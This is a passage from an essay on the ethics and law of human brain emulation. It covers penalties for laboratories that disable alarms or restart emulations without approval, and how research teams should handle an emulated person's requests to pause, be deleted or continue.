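Lawsuits would still require evidence of distress, which is hard to get from a faulty emulation. It would be easier to prove that a laboratory had disabled an alarm, deleted a recording or restarted an emulation without approval. The law could make these acts offences whether or not anyone could show that the emulation had suffered. Birch's proposed licences would help because they would require companies to follow a code of practice that includes transparency. He wants such rules to stay ahead of the technology,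 so they would apply before anyone had built a convincing emulation of a mouse.

### When the emulation asks to stop

If an emulated human asks to stop, the team should pause the run at once. Human volunteers can normally leave an experiment without giving a reason, and Birch lists freedom from scientific experimentation without consent among the rights that international law treats as absolute. The person who agreed to the brain scan could not know what the emulation would experience, so their consent should not override the emulation's request.

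A fault might have produced the words. An emulation with a damaged speech circuit could say "stop" when it meant "yes", or repeat the word without meaning anything. The team can investigate this while the emulation is paused. Even if the request had only a small chance of being genuine, ignoring it would risk much more harm than a brief pause.

Deciding what to do after an emulation asks to be paused is harder, because it would have to run again to explain itself. Before the scan, the original person could say under what conditions they would accept a short conversation after such a request, for example five simulated minutes in a quiet room with pain signals blocked. The team should leave the emulation paused if it repeats its request, or if the person refused any restart in advance.

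A request for deletion needs more caution because deletion is permanent. An emulation might ask to die because of a fault that developers could repair, as a patient in severe but treatable pain might. The team should stop the run immediately, but keep the saved state until an independent panel has considered the request and any instructions the original person left. Keeping the saved state indefinitely would risk someone restarting it without permission.

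If one of ten copies asks to stop, the team should end that copy's run and pause the other nine to check for the same fault. Those nine could then decide whether to continue.

An emulated person might also ask to continue during an alarm. The team should give this request some weight, because the person may value the work or be willing to accept some discomfort. But they might be confused, or afraid that a pause would be permanent. The team could pause briefly, examine the recording, explain what it found and ask again. An emulation that never asks to stop has not necessarily agreed to continue, since it may be unable to speak or may not know that anyone is listening.
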